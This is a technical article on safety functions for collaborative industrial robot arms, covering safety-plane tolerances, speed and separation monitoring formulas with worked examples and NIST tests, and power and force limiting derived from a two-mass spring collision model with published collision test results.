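Universal Robots' *UR5 User Manual* (2020), which covers an older generation of arms, defines a tolerance as the gap between the safety limit and the highest value the arm uses in normal operation. The speed tolerance was 150 millimetres per second, so an arm with a limit of 250 normally moved at no more than 100. The gap allows for brief deviations, for example when a heavy part makes the arm overshoot its planned speed.

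If the older arm's predicted path came closer to a plane than the tolerance allowed, the controller aborted the program. If the tool crossed the plane anyway, the safety system triggered a category 0 stop.

If the current tolerances work the same way, an arm with a limit of 250 millimetres per second can now move at no more than 200, and its tool can work no closer than 40 millimetres to a plane. To let the program reach a fixture 30 millimetres inside the plane, the integrator could move either the fixture or the plane, which would have to go 10 millimetres outwards. The manual requires the risk assessment to use the limits without tolerances, so it must assume that the tool can reach the plane. If the worker's area begins right behind the plane, the integrator has to move the fixture, because moving the plane would extend the tool's assumed reach into that area.

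The current list of safety functions gives the 40 millimetres without this definition. An integrator who is unsure whether the tool could also overshoot the plane by that amount should leave a margin on both sides or measure the overshoot during validation. Tolerances can also change with the software version, so a program that ran close to a plane may no longer run after an update.

When someone guides the older arm by hand, it resists with growing force starting about 50 millimetres before the plane, but a strong enough push can still move the tool across. The position limits would then prevent anyone from bringing the arm back, so the arm starts up in a recovery mode that switches them off. In this mode, the arm can move only slowly and cannot run programs.

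### The 250 mm/s ceiling for manual work

People programming a robot often stand next to the arm to see exactly where the tool is. ISO 10218 therefore limits the tool's speed to 250 millimetres per second in the ordinary manual mode, to give them time to step away or stop the robot. If someone takes half a second to react to an unexpected movement, the tool travels 125 millimetres in that time. At 2 metres per second, it would travel one metre.

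The speed limit is much older than the 2016 contact limits, so it can't have been derived from them. American robot standards also gave it as 10 inches (254 millimetres) per second. It is most likely a round number that standards committees judged slow enough for a person to react to. Contact at this speed can still cause harm, for example if the arm traps a hand against a bench.

ABB applies the speed limit to the tool centre point, the wrist centre and the elbow, and the integrator can lower this limit. The other limits on tool and joint speed are inactive in manual mode, but the position limits still stop the arm. The operator can then release the enabling switch, press it again and move the arm back to a permitted position.

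Some programs need testing at full speed, and the 2025 edition has a separate high-speed manual mode with its own conditions. On a Universal Robots arm, the operator can raise the speed above 250 millimetres per second with a slider on the teach pendant. Each time the operator presses the enabling switch, the limit returns to 250.

### Switching between normal and reduced settings

An arm that always moves slowly enough to be safe near people wastes time when nobody is there. Universal Robots therefore lets the integrator enter two sets of limits, normal and reduced. The reduced set can change nine limits, including those for speed, position, force and stopping distance. The company stresses that "reduced" is a way to change the settings of the safety functions, not a safety function itself.

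A plane or an external signal can trigger the switch. A trigger plane, unlike an ordinary safety plane, lets the tool pass through. On the older arms, the more permissive value of each limit applied within 20 millimetres of the plane, and all the reduced limits applied once the tool had crossed. The arm began to brake earlier if it was predicted to cross the plane too fast.

An external signal, such as one from a scanner, gives no such warning. Universal Robots allows up to 500 milliseconds before the reduced settings take effect. An arm moving at 1.0 metre per second could travel up to half a metre in that time, while the person who triggered the scanner keeps walking. The integrator must include this delay when calculating how far away the scanner has to detect people.

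Switching also works better for speed than for position. An arm moving too fast for the reduced settings can slow down, but an arm already beyond a newly active plane is in violation at any speed. On the older generation, this violation triggered a category 0 stop. The task program therefore has to bring the arm back before the signal arrives, or the cell has to delay the person until the arm is back.

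The 2025 edition covers such changes under "dynamic limiting", which alters the robot's permitted space during operation. Suppose a robot serves two loading stations. While a worker loads the left station, a safety signal activates a zone that keeps the robot out of that side, so it works on the right. When the worker changes sides, the signals swap the zones. Hartmann and colleagues call dynamic limiting a significant innovation, but manufacturers were already selling arms with trigger planes and switchable limits. The main change is that the standard now treats these as full safety functions.

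### Parts that the limits do not cover

A plane limits only the points the safety controller monitors. Universal Robots' *Safety Planes* warns that the limit applies to the elbow and to spheres around the tool, and that other parts of the arm may cross the plane. The integrator can also switch off the limit for the elbow. The older arms limited only the tool centre point.

A long workpiece can therefore reach through a plane without triggering a stop. Suppose a gripper holds a 600-millimetre rod by its middle, and the integrator has defined a sphere with a radius of 100 millimetres around the gripper. If the rod points towards the plane, its end can be 200 millimetres past the plane while the sphere is still on the permitted side. The integrator could increase the radius to 300 millimetres, but the gripper would then have to stay that far from the plane even when empty.

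ABB's larger packages can store the shapes of up to 16 tools, but the safety controller must receive the correct selection through a safety-rated connection. Otherwise the position and orientation limits apply to the wrong tool, as the speed limit did in the longer-gripper example.

The surroundings can also change. Universal Robots defines positions relative to the robot's base, so a plane stays where it is if someone pushes the bench 100 millimetres closer to the robot. On the older arms, an integrator could copy a plane's position from a reference point that the task program also used. If a programmer later moved the reference point to match the bench, the program used the new position, but the plane did not move until someone updated the safety settings.

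## Speed and separation monitoring: stopping before contact

The limits described so far apply whether or not anyone is near the arm. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) adds a sensor that detects people, often a laser scanner. The protective separation distance, Sp, is the smallest distance between a person and the moving robot at which the robot can still stop before the person reaches it:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

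The first three terms are the distances the person and the robot cover before the robot stops. C allows for a hand or arm that is already ahead of what the sensor detects. Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Robot engineers know the separation distance formula from ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 puts it in Annex L, which is normative, so integrators must follow it if they claim conformity. The next annex, on contact limits, is only informative.

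### The terms in a worked example

Suppose a worker walks towards the arm at the assembly bench at 1.6 metres per second, while the arm moves towards the worker at 1.0 metre per second. As in the safety-plane example, the safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react. The arm then brakes at 3.33 metres per second squared, which takes another 0.3 seconds. C and the two uncertainties add up to 0.3 metres. The table also shows the result for an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second, which needs only 0.075 seconds to brake.

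| Term | Calculation | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh, the worker's approach | Worker's speed × (reaction time + braking time) | 0.640 m | 0.280 m |
| Sr, the arm's travel before it brakes | Arm's speed × reaction time | 0.100 m | 0.025 m |
| Ss, the arm's braking distance | Arm's speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) | 0.150 m | 0.009 m |
| C + Zd + Zr | Set for the installation | 0.300 m | 0.300 m |
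| Sp | Sum | 1.190 m | 0.614 m |

The worker's walking accounts for more than half of the 1.19 metres. Slowing the arm to a quarter of its speed only about halves the distance, because the worker still walks during the reaction time and the 0.3 metres stay the same. Even an arm that barely moves needs 0.46 metres. Both the worker and the arm keep moving during the reaction time, so at an arm speed of 1.0 metre per second, every extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 metres.

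This calculation assumes the arm's speed is constant until it brakes. If the arm is still accelerating at 3.33 metres per second squared when the sensor detects the worker, it reaches 1.33 metres per second before it starts to brake, and the distance grows to 1.48 metres. An integrator can avoid this problem by using the arm's safety-rated speed limit in the formula instead of its current speed.

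### Where the values come from

The worker's speed comes from ISO 13855, a general standard on where to place scanners, light curtains and other safeguards. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the 2024 edition's speeds as 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for hands and arms. If the higher speed gives a distance of more than 0.5 metres, the designer may recalculate with the lower speed, but the new distance must be at least 0.5 metres. Both distances in the example exceed 0.5 metres.

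People can move faster than this. The standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), describes the speeds in a note as "time tested and proven in practical experience", but does not consider running, jumping or falling. A worker who trips and falls towards the arm could therefore reach it before it stops, even if every device works correctly.

The new ISO 10218-2 appeared three months after the 2024 edition but cites the 2010 edition by date, so under ISO's rules only the 2010 edition applies. Both editions use a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, but the 2024 edition is more explicit about machines that move. Its basic formula assumes a stationary hazard. Pilz explains that for a moving hazard, the designer adds the distance the hazard travels, allowing for any acceleration before the controls react.

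C depends heavily on the sensor. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a test system built at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with scanners about 0.4 metres above the floor that detected only people's legs. The system allowed 0.9 metres around the person and 0.25 metres around the robot, partly to cover the bodies themselves, because it measured between centre points. If the arm at the bench needed the same combined allowance of 1.15 metres instead of 0.3, its separation distance at 1.0 metre per second would be 2.04 metres. The 0.3 metres in the example is therefore suitable only for a sensor that detects hands and arms as well as legs.

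The robot's position is usually known more accurately than the person's. The NIST robot's position errors were below 11 millimetres even at 2 metres per second with a 20-kilogram load. The infrared cameras that NIST used as an independent check on its tests were off by up to 53 millimetres.

Designers take the deceleration from the stopping data that the manufacturer must supply under Part 1, or measure it on site. The reaction time is harder to obtain because it includes delays in the sensor, the logic unit and the robot. If designers measure the whole time from detection to standstill, ISO 13855 requires them to use the highest of ten measurements, according to Pilz.

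NIST separated the delays without access to the inside of the robot controller. The researchers had the robot break a light beam at different speeds and recorded where it stopped. The beam sensor responded within 0.3 milliseconds, so almost all the delay was the robot's own. Travel during the reaction time grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. The researchers could therefore fit a curve to the stopping positions to get both the reaction time, 0.113 seconds, and the deceleration, 5.0 metres per second squared. They then repeated the runs with the laser scanners and calculated from the extra distance that detecting a person took another 0.251 seconds, more than twice as long as the robot's own reaction.

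### From distance to permitted speed

An integrator who knows the distance can solve the formula for the speed. With a measured distance D, worker's speed h, reaction time T, deceleration a and m for the sum of C, Zd and Zr, the highest permitted speed of the arm is

v = √(h² + (aT)² + 2a(D − m)) − aT − h

If h and m are zero, this is the formula for an arm that approaches a safety plane. A person is in effect a boundary that moves towards the arm. For the arm at the bench, the formula gives these speeds:

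| Distance to the worker | Permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 0.46 m or less | 0 |
| 0.6 m | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.52 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.78 m/s |
| 1.19 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.81 m/s |

The curve bends slightly, so a straight ramp from standstill at 0.46 metres to full speed at 1.19 metres stays below it everywhere. At 0.8 metres, the ramp would permit 0.47 metres per second instead of the curve's 0.52. A simple rule like this reduces speed only slightly and is easier to check.

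### Fixed scanner fields and continuous monitoring

A safety system can apply the formula without calculating anything while the robot runs. Usually, a laser scanner near the floor monitors two fixed areas. The robot slows down when someone enters the outer area, called the warning field, and stops when someone enters the inner area, called the protective field.

If the integrator draws the protective field around the arm's whole restricted space, the sum doesn't need to include the arm's own travel, because the arm cannot leave that space even while braking. For the arm at the bench, the field has to extend 0.94 metres beyond the edge of the restricted space, with 0.64 metres for the worker's approach and 0.3 metres for the allowances.

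A warning field allows a smaller protective field. If the arm has slowed to 0.25 metres per second by the time the worker reaches the protective field, 0.58 metres is enough. The arm takes about a third of a second to slow down, and the worker walks 0.52 metres in that time, so the warning field must begin 1.10 metres from the edge. If switching to the lower speed takes the 500 milliseconds that Universal Robots allows, that distance rises to 1.38 metres. The lower speed must be a safety-rated limit. If only the task program slows the arm, the protective field must stay at 0.94 metres.

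A fixed field triggers a stop regardless of where the arm is. Suppose the arm is picking up a part 1.2 metres inside the edge of its restricted space when a worker comes within 0.9 metres of that edge from outside. The arm stops, even though the worker is 2.1 metres away from it. A system that continuously measured the distance between them could let the arm move at about 1.9 metres per second.

Such a system needs reliable positions for both the person and the arm at every moment. The integrator must also validate it for many combinations of position and speed, while a scanner field has only two states, occupied or clear. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* compares three options for one job, fastening collars on an aircraft fuselage: a fence, fixed sensors, and a fully dynamic safety space around an autonomous robot.

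### The NIST tests

Much of the early evidence on continuous monitoring comes from NIST, which helped draft the SSM part of ISO/TS 15066. Szabo and colleagues tested a version of the formula on a seven-axis robot hanging from a rail. Two laser scanners faced each other about 5 metres apart, and software grouped their readings into legs, then grouped the legs into people. The robot moved back and forth along a line of about 2 metres while the researchers pushed a mannequin on a wheeled platform towards it. Infrared cameras tracked both to check whether the robot stopped before the mannequin came too close.

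The draft specification allowed two ways of choosing the speeds in the formula. In the static version, the system assumed the person always approached at 2.0 metres per second. With the robot at 0.5 metres per second and a total reaction time of 0.41 seconds, it stopped the robot at a distance of 2.15 metres. The robot came to rest in time on every approach. In the dynamic version, the system used the measured speeds of the robot and the mannequin. It stopped the robot in time at 0.5 and 1.0 metres per second, but at 2.0 metres per second the robot was still moving when the mannequin reached the contact threshold.

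Szabo and colleagues suggested that errors in the mannequin's measured position might be the cause. Another possible explanation is in their printed formula, where the braking terms are still those for a robot at 0.5 metres per second. Those terms allow 0.025 metres for braking, but a robot moving at 2.0 metres per second needs 0.40 metres at the deceleration NIST had measured. If the software used the formula as printed, it ordered the stop too late. The printed calculation also leaves out the 0.25 metres around the robot.

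The tests also revealed weaknesses in the sensing. One person could hide another from the scanners. The software could identify the hidden areas, but the researchers had not yet connected this information to the part that stopped the robot. The software also ignored any place where a fixed object had stood during the background recording. If someone moved the object without re-recording the background, a person could enter undetected through the space it had occupied.

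None of this equipment had a safety qualification. The stop commands travelled over an ordinary network to a background task on the robot controller, which helps explain the long reaction time.

Marvel and Norcross, two members of the team, later analysed the formula in the published specification. In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (2016), they use calculations and test results to examine its inputs and expected performance. They treat SSM as a function that an external observing system adds to the robot, so the quality of that system largely determines how well SSM works. RIA, a US robotics trade body that is now part of A3, planned a technical report on validating SSM, with test methods for separation distances and guidance on measuring the speeds and positions involved.

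### Needless stops

A common objection to SSM is that it stops robots when nobody is in danger. The formula treats every person nearby as walking straight at the robot, while most are standing at their work or passing by. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* argues that most safety improvements have made these installations less efficient and therefore less accepted. In a 2025 survey of German integrators by Bauernhansl, Huber and Kraus, 75 percent said safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often.

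One way to reduce the stops is to keep the formula but choose a better protective field. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this in two working production cells at two companies. A large field lets the robot move fast, but it extends into areas where people pass by, and each person who enters it stops the robot. A smaller field causes fewer stops but requires a slower robot or harder braking. For the arm at the bench, reducing the separation distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres would lower the permitted speed from 1.57 to 1.27 metres per second. Which field is more productive depends on how many people pass by, which nobody knows when the cell is new.

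The researchers, who work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation in Stuttgart, therefore mounted a depth camera in each cell for several shifts. Software located each person on the floor plan and judged whether the person was working at the cell or just passing. The method then replays the recorded paths against each permissible field and counts the stops it would have caused. It recommends the field with the lowest cost:

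cost = cs × stop rate + cp × (1 − permitted speed ÷ normal speed)

Here cs is the production time lost per stop, and cp is the time lost by running slowly.

In one cell, the method reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, which still met the separation requirement. Productivity across the two cells rose by 9 percent on average over the test period. Two cells are too few to show what other factories could expect, and the researchers call the figures indicative. The companies' data are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much of the gain came from the new fields.

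These cells were in regular production, and their installed laser scanners still stopped the robots. The camera had no safety rating and no connection to the robot. A safety engineer reviewed each proposed field, which then had to pass the normal acceptance procedure. A camera error could therefore lead to a poor recommendation but could not disable the protection. The companies would not have allowed the camera into a working cell otherwise.

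The researchers found only two companies willing to take part, and both were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed acceptance, because any change requires a new risk assessment. In the German survey, only 32 percent of respondents thought it worthwhile to reassess a running cell with such data. The researchers conclude that the method would be most useful before a cell goes into operation.

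### Using the person's measured motion

A more ambitious approach uses the person's actual movement instead of the assumed walking speed. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) does this with a control barrier function, a quantity that stays positive as long as the system is safe. The controller chooses only commands that should keep this quantity from falling below zero. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly the controller lets it fall.

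In this study, the quantity is the smallest distance predicted between person and robot if the robot had to brake now, minus a required minimum of 0.25 metres. The prediction assumes the robot continues for 0.15 seconds and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, while the person continues with the measured speed and acceleration. The smallest distance may occur before the robot stops, for example if the person is already slowing down. The controller repeats the prediction 500 times a second.

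Parma and colleagues built two controllers around this function. Method I follows the planned path as closely as safety permits but may deviate from it by any amount. Method II can also slow down along the path, and may leave it only within a set corridor. The comparison controller, which represents standard industrial SSM, never leaves the path and adjusts its speed with the formula for permitted speed given above. All three performed the same pick-and-place task with the same recording of a person's movements, in a simulation lasting 15,000 seconds (just over four hours).

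| | Standard SSM | Method I | Method II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed laps | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Waypoints reached | 100% | 62.91% | 92.91% |
| Mean path error, simulation | Stays on path | 0.0384 m | 0.0143 m |
| Mean path error, real robot | Stays on path | 0.0232 m | 0.0113 m |

In simulation, Method II had a 63 percent lower mean path error than Method I, which is the study's headline result. On a real UR10e arm from Universal Robots, the error was 51 percent lower. Both methods are the researchers' own controllers, and path error measures how closely the robot followed its path, not how safe it was.

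The number of laps reflects needless stops more directly. Method II completed 19 times as many laps as standard SSM, but unlike standard SSM, it both used measured human motion and could move around the person. Testing a controller with measured motion and a fixed path would show how much each difference contributed. None of the three performance measures counts how often the robot came too close.

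In tests on the real arm, the distance sometimes fell below the required minimum while the robot was still approaching. This happened when the person moved quickly towards the robot, which was already braking or turning away but could not reverse fast enough. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing the 0.25 metres to allow for errors in the estimated motion. They write that their method mathematically guarantees safety, but this holds only as long as people move as predicted and the robot can brake or turn as hard as the controller requires.

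This was a laboratory trial. A stereo camera tracked 18 points on the person's body, and the control software ran in Python on a desktop computer. In 0.0004 percent of cycles, about seven times an hour, the software did not find a solution in time and repeated its previous command. Repeating a command for two milliseconds is probably harmless, but certifying the software as a safety function would require evidence that missed cycles cannot add up to a dangerous delay.

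The main reply to the objection about needless stops is that measured motion can replace the worst case only if the sensing is safety-rated. When the formula assumes that the worker moves at a fixed 1.6 metres per second, the sensor only has to measure the worker's position. If the sensor also measures the worker's speed, a tracker that wrongly registers a walking worker as standing still makes the arm go faster. The tracker is then part of the safety function, and its PFH counts towards the total. Bajrami and colleagues likewise expect that adjusting fields during operation would require safety-rated perception and be considerably more demanding than their method.

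Suitable sensors are starting to appear. IEC TS 61496-4-3, a specification for protective devices that use stereo cameras, came out in 2022, and Parma and colleagues report that suppliers have since begun to offer certified real-time tracking of people. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 also covers such devices.

Even a certified tracker would measure only the worker's current speed, not how fast they might move next. Suppose a worker stands 0.8 metres from the arm. If the formula uses the measured speed of zero, it permits the arm to approach at 1.52 metres per second instead of 0.52. If the worker then steps forward at normal walking speed, they collide while the arm is still moving at almost 1 metre per second. A designer who wants to use measured speeds therefore also needs a limit on how quickly a person can start to move. It is simpler to take only the worker's position from a certified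 sensor and keep the assumed 1.6 metres per second. The arm would still slow down for a worker close by, but it would no longer stop for one 2 metres away.

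## Power and force limiting: from a permitted force to a permitted speed

When people have to work closer to a moving arm than the separation distance allows, power and force limiting (PFL) permits contact within set limits. Hartmann and colleagues note that force limiting is a binding requirement in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, but the annex with the contact limits is not binding.

An integrator cannot set the arm's speed limit from the permitted force alone, because the force on a worker's hand depends on the arm's mass as well as its speed, and on whether the hand can move away. The 2016 specification therefore contains a formula that converts a permitted force into a permitted speed, and the 2025 edition keeps it.

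### Trapped and free body parts

In a quasi-static contact, the arm presses a body part against something, such as a hand against the bench. In a transient contact, which lasts less than half a second, it strikes a body part that can recoil. The permitted forces come mainly from tests of when people begin to feel pain. For most of the body, the specification permits twice as much force in a transient contact as in a quasi-static one. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the specification permits no increase for the skull, forehead and face.

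A trapped hand first receives an impact and then remains under pressure. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) requires integrators to check the initial peak force against a higher limit than the lasting force. For a hand, the limits are 280 newtons during the first half second and 140 newtons after that.

In their 2022 paper *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues say that the 2016 specification did not define the two contact types consistently. One passage distinguishes them only by whether the body part can recoil, while a later one also uses how long the contact lasts. Many arms now back away when they detect a collision, so a hand pinned against the bench may be free again within half a second. Such a brief trapping fits neither of the later passage's definitions. A white paper from the TÜV Austria group treats it as transient contact. An integrator who follows the white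 paper could use the formula for a free hand, which in the example below permits nine times the speed allowed for a trapped hand. Kirschner and colleagues recommend separate terms for whether the body part can move and for the phase of the contact.

### Two masses and a spring

The formula comes from a simple model of a collision. The robot is a mass m_R, the body part is a mass m_H, and the soft tissue between them is a spring with stiffness k. The robot approaches at speed v, and the body part is at rest. Zanella and colleagues derive the limit as follows:

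1. The spring is shortest when both masses move at the same speed, v\*. Momentum stays the same, so m_R·v = (m_R + m_H)·v\*.
2. The kinetic energy lost by then is ½m_R·v² − ½(m_R + m_H)·v\*². Inserting v\* from step 1 gives ½·[m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H)]·v².
3. The spring has stored this energy. A spring compressed by a distance x pushes back with a force F = kx and stores ½kx², which equals F²/(2k).
4. Setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the highest speed at which the force does not exceed F:

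v = (F/√k) · √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (Tonola, Faroni and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula. The last version of the formula that Zanella and colleagues print is missing a square root.

The specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that the derivation doesn't need this assumption, because the force peaks when the spring is most compressed, before any bounce.

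Suppose the arm at the assembly bench has 20 kilograms of moving parts and carries a load of 2 kilograms, including the gripper. The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half the moving mass plus the whole load, which gives 12 kilograms. The table uses the specification's values for the human body, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). For a trapped hand, m_H is infinite, so 1/m_H is zero.

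| Contact | Permitted force | Stiffness | Mass of body part | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Free chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Free face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s |
| Trapped hand, first half second | 280 N | 75 N/mm | Infinite | 0.30 m/s |
| Trapped hand, lasting force | 140 N | 75 N/mm | Infinite | 0.15 m/s |

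The chest is softer than the hand and can absorb three times as much energy before the force reaches 280 newtons (1.57 joules instead of 0.52). But its speed limit is less than half the hand's, because the chest is much heavier. The robot arm quickly pushes the light hand along with it, so only about 5 percent of the arm's kinetic energy compresses the hand's tissue, compared with 77 percent for the chest.

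The masses in the specification can be larger than those of the body parts themselves. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but the specification uses 2 because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. For thighs and lower legs it uses 75 kilograms, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull a leg back from an impact.

The speed in the formula is the speed at which the arm and the body part approach each other. If a worker's hand moves towards the arm at 1.0 metre per second, the arm may move at only 0.35 metres per second. At 2.0 metres per second, the speed that ISO 13855 assumes for hands, the worker would exceed the limit even if the arm stood still, so a speed limit on the robot cannot prevent every painful contact.

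### What the model leaves out

Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification for not treating the trapped case separately. The specification lowers the permitted force for quasi-static contact but does not change the mass of the body part. For the arm at the bench, a permitted force of 140 newtons and a hand mass of 0.6 kilograms give a speed limit of 0.68 metres per second. If the hand can't move, the model predicts about 640 newtons at that speed. The integrator should therefore treat the body part's mass as infinite wherever the arm could trap someone.

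Collision tests show how much the force depends on whether the struck object can move. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, measured 2,250 collisions with two collaborative arms and a conventional industrial robot, the KUKA Cybertech, which weighs about 255 kilograms. When the Cybertech hit a measuring device on a 5.3-kilogram sliding mount, the force stayed below 280 newtons at speeds up to 0.6 metres per second, even without padding. They then fixed the device in place and fitted the robot with a pad that stopped it on contact. In one direction, the force exceeded 500 newtons, the most the device could measure, at speeds above 0.30 metres per second.

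The model also assumes that no outside force acts on the two masses, but a robot's motors keep driving it forward until the controller reacts. At 0.15 metres per second, the arm at the bench would travel 15 millimetres during its reaction time of 0.1 seconds. Compressing a spring of 75 newtons per millimetre that far takes more than 1,100 newtons, so the motors could press with their full force. Even an arm that stays within the speed limit for a trapped hand therefore needs a limit on its force. In tests by Svarny and colleagues, the KUKA iiwa, a collaborative arm weighing only 22 kilograms, exceeded 500 newtons even at low speeds when neither its torque monitoring nor a contact-sensing pad could stop it.

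The formula also has no term for contact area, so it does not account for the specification's pressure limits. If the hand's limits are 200 newtons per square centimetre for pressure and 280 newtons for force, an edge with a contact area of 0.5 square centimetres may press with only 100 newtons. This lowers the speed limit for a free hand from 1.35 to 0.48 metres per second. With a contact area of 1 square centimetre, the speed limit is 0.97 metres per second.

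Zanella and colleagues write that doubling the contact area to 2 square centimetres would double the permitted speed, but this is true only if the robot does not reach the force limit first. In the example, the pressure limit would allow 400 newtons over 2 square centimetres, but the force limit remains 280 newtons. DGUV requires both limits because a broad or padded surface can overload deeper tissue even when the pressure on the skin is low.

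### How heavy is the robot?

The specification's estimate of the robot's effective mass is the same for every posture. In reality, the effective mass depends on how the arm is bent and in which direction it hits. A person's outstretched arm is easy to push sideways, but pushing it end-on towards the shoulder also moves the body behind it. For a robot, the effective mass in direction u is

m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

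The matrix M describes the arm's inertia at its joints, and J relates joint speeds to the speed of the contact point. Both change with the arm's posture.

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the specification's speed limit "severely conservative", largely because its estimate of the robot's mass is often too high. Zanella and colleagues calculated how much this lowers the permitted speed of a Franka Emika Panda arm without a load. They compared the specification's constant estimate of 5.5 kilograms with the posture-dependent mass in 20 directions at each of a set of points throughout the workspace. The table converts their percentages into speeds in metres per second.

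| Body part | Free, posture-dependent mass | Free, constant mass | Trapped, posture-dependent mass | Trapped, constant mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back and shoulders | 1.77 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 1.69 | 1.32 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Face | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Assuming a constant mass for the robot lowers the permitted speed most for heavy body parts. For a light part such as the lower arm, the robot's mass matters less, and most of the reduction comes from assuming that the person may be trapped. A robot that can't detect which body part it might hit must use the limits for the face for the whole body. For the back, knowing the body part, the posture and that nothing could trap the person would raise the speed limit from 0.10 to 1.77 metres per second. These figures are calculated averages, and an actual robot would need reliable sensors to use them.

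The constant mass estimate can also be too low. Zanella and colleagues note that the posture-dependent mass exceeds it in some postures, so the formula permits too much speed there. Near a singularity, the effective mass becomes very large in some directions, and the specification recommends avoiding contact in such postures.

Kirschner and colleagues measured larger errors when they tested four collaborative arms against a fixed device that imitated a trapped hand. They chose speeds between 0.28 and 0.40 metres per second, at which the formula predicts no more than 280 newtons. The measured forces ranged from 228 to 427 newtons and exceeded 280 in five of the eight cases. The highest force came from a Techman TM5. Its manufacturer did not publish the mass of the moving parts, so the researchers had used the robot's total mass and expected the formula to overestimate the force. All four arms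 also hit harder near the centre of their workspace than further out.

Using a more accurate mass did not solve the problem. For the Franka arm, the posture-dependent formula gave 2.9 kilograms instead of 5.5, which raised the calculated speed limit from 0.40 to 0.55 metres per second. At the higher speed, the arm produced 347 and 413 newtons in the two test positions, up from 228 and 289 at the lower speed. The specification's high mass estimate probably made up for effects the model leaves out, such as the push of the motors. An integrator who corrects only the mass could therefore lose a safety margin without noticing.

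Kirschner and colleagues also report that the formula overestimated the force on a person's back, but their figures do not support this for a trapped back. They list the same speeds for a trapped back as for a trapped hand. Because the back has a lower stiffness, 35 newtons per millimetre, the formula predicts about 175 newtons at those speeds. The robot arms produced between 147 and 311 newtons, so the formula underestimated the force in most cases.

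Svarny and colleagues found that the formula could be too strict or too lenient for the same arm, Universal Robots' UR10e. For a peak force of 280 newtons on a trapped hand, the formula permits a speed of 0.26 metres per second. At some test points, the arm could move at 0.3 metres per second without exceeding this force, but at another, with the least restrictive safety settings, the force was above 280 newtons even at 0.2. The researchers also calculated the arm's apparent mass from the measured impulse, which is the force added up over the duration of the impact. At low speeds, the result was as high as 60 kilograms, five times the mass calculated from the arm's posture. They suggest that the controller's behaviour has to be considered as well as the mass.

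Even the specification's simple rule can be interpreted in different ways. For the UR10e, Svarny and colleagues counted about 30 kilograms of moving parts and calculated an effective mass of 15 kilograms, while Kirschner and colleagues calculated 10.9 kilograms. With the lower figure, the permitted speed against a trapped hand is 17 percent higher.

### Limiting speed before contact and force afterwards

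A robot can control the first impact only by moving slowly enough beforehand. In the spring model, the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact for a free hand, 20 for the trapped hand and 30 for the chest. The safety controller at the bench needs 100 milliseconds to react, so the first peak has passed before it responds.

Tests by Svarny and colleagues support this. They covered the robot arms with AIRSKIN, a commercial air-filled pad that detects contact through a rise in pressure. When the measuring device was free to move, the peak force was the same whether the pad triggered a stop or only cushioned the blow. The stop still matters after the first peak, because a robot that doesn't detect the contact could push the person into something and trap them there.

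After contact, the safety controller has to keep the lasting force low. The KUKA iiwa has a torque sensor in each joint, so it can monitor external torque, the part of the measured torque not caused by the robot's own weight and movement. In the tests, it stopped when external torque exceeded 10 newton-metres. A force of 20 newtons reaches this limit if it acts half a metre from a joint's axis, but at 0.1 metres it takes 100 newtons. A push aimed straight at the axis produces no torque in that joint, although other joints may detect it.

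The UR10e has limits on force, momentum and power, which the integrator can set individually or choose as a preset. Svarny and colleagues used two of the four presets:

| Limit | Second most restrictive preset | Least restrictive preset |
|---|---|---|
| Force at the tool and elbow | 120 N | 250 N |
| Momentum | 10 kg·m/s | 100 kg·m/s |
| Power | 200 W | 1,000 W |
| Speed of the tool and elbow | 0.75 m/s | 5.0 m/s |

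Momentum is mass times speed, so a momentum limit slows the arm when it carries more weight. With an effective mass of 12 kilograms, a limit of 10 kilogram-metres per second permits a speed of 0.83 metres per second. If the load increases from 2 to 8 kilograms, the effective mass rises to 18 kilograms and the permitted speed falls to 0.56 metres per second. For contact with the chest, the spring model allows the 12-kilogram arm only 0.58 metres per second, so the integrator would have to lower the momentum limit to 7 kilogram-metres per second.

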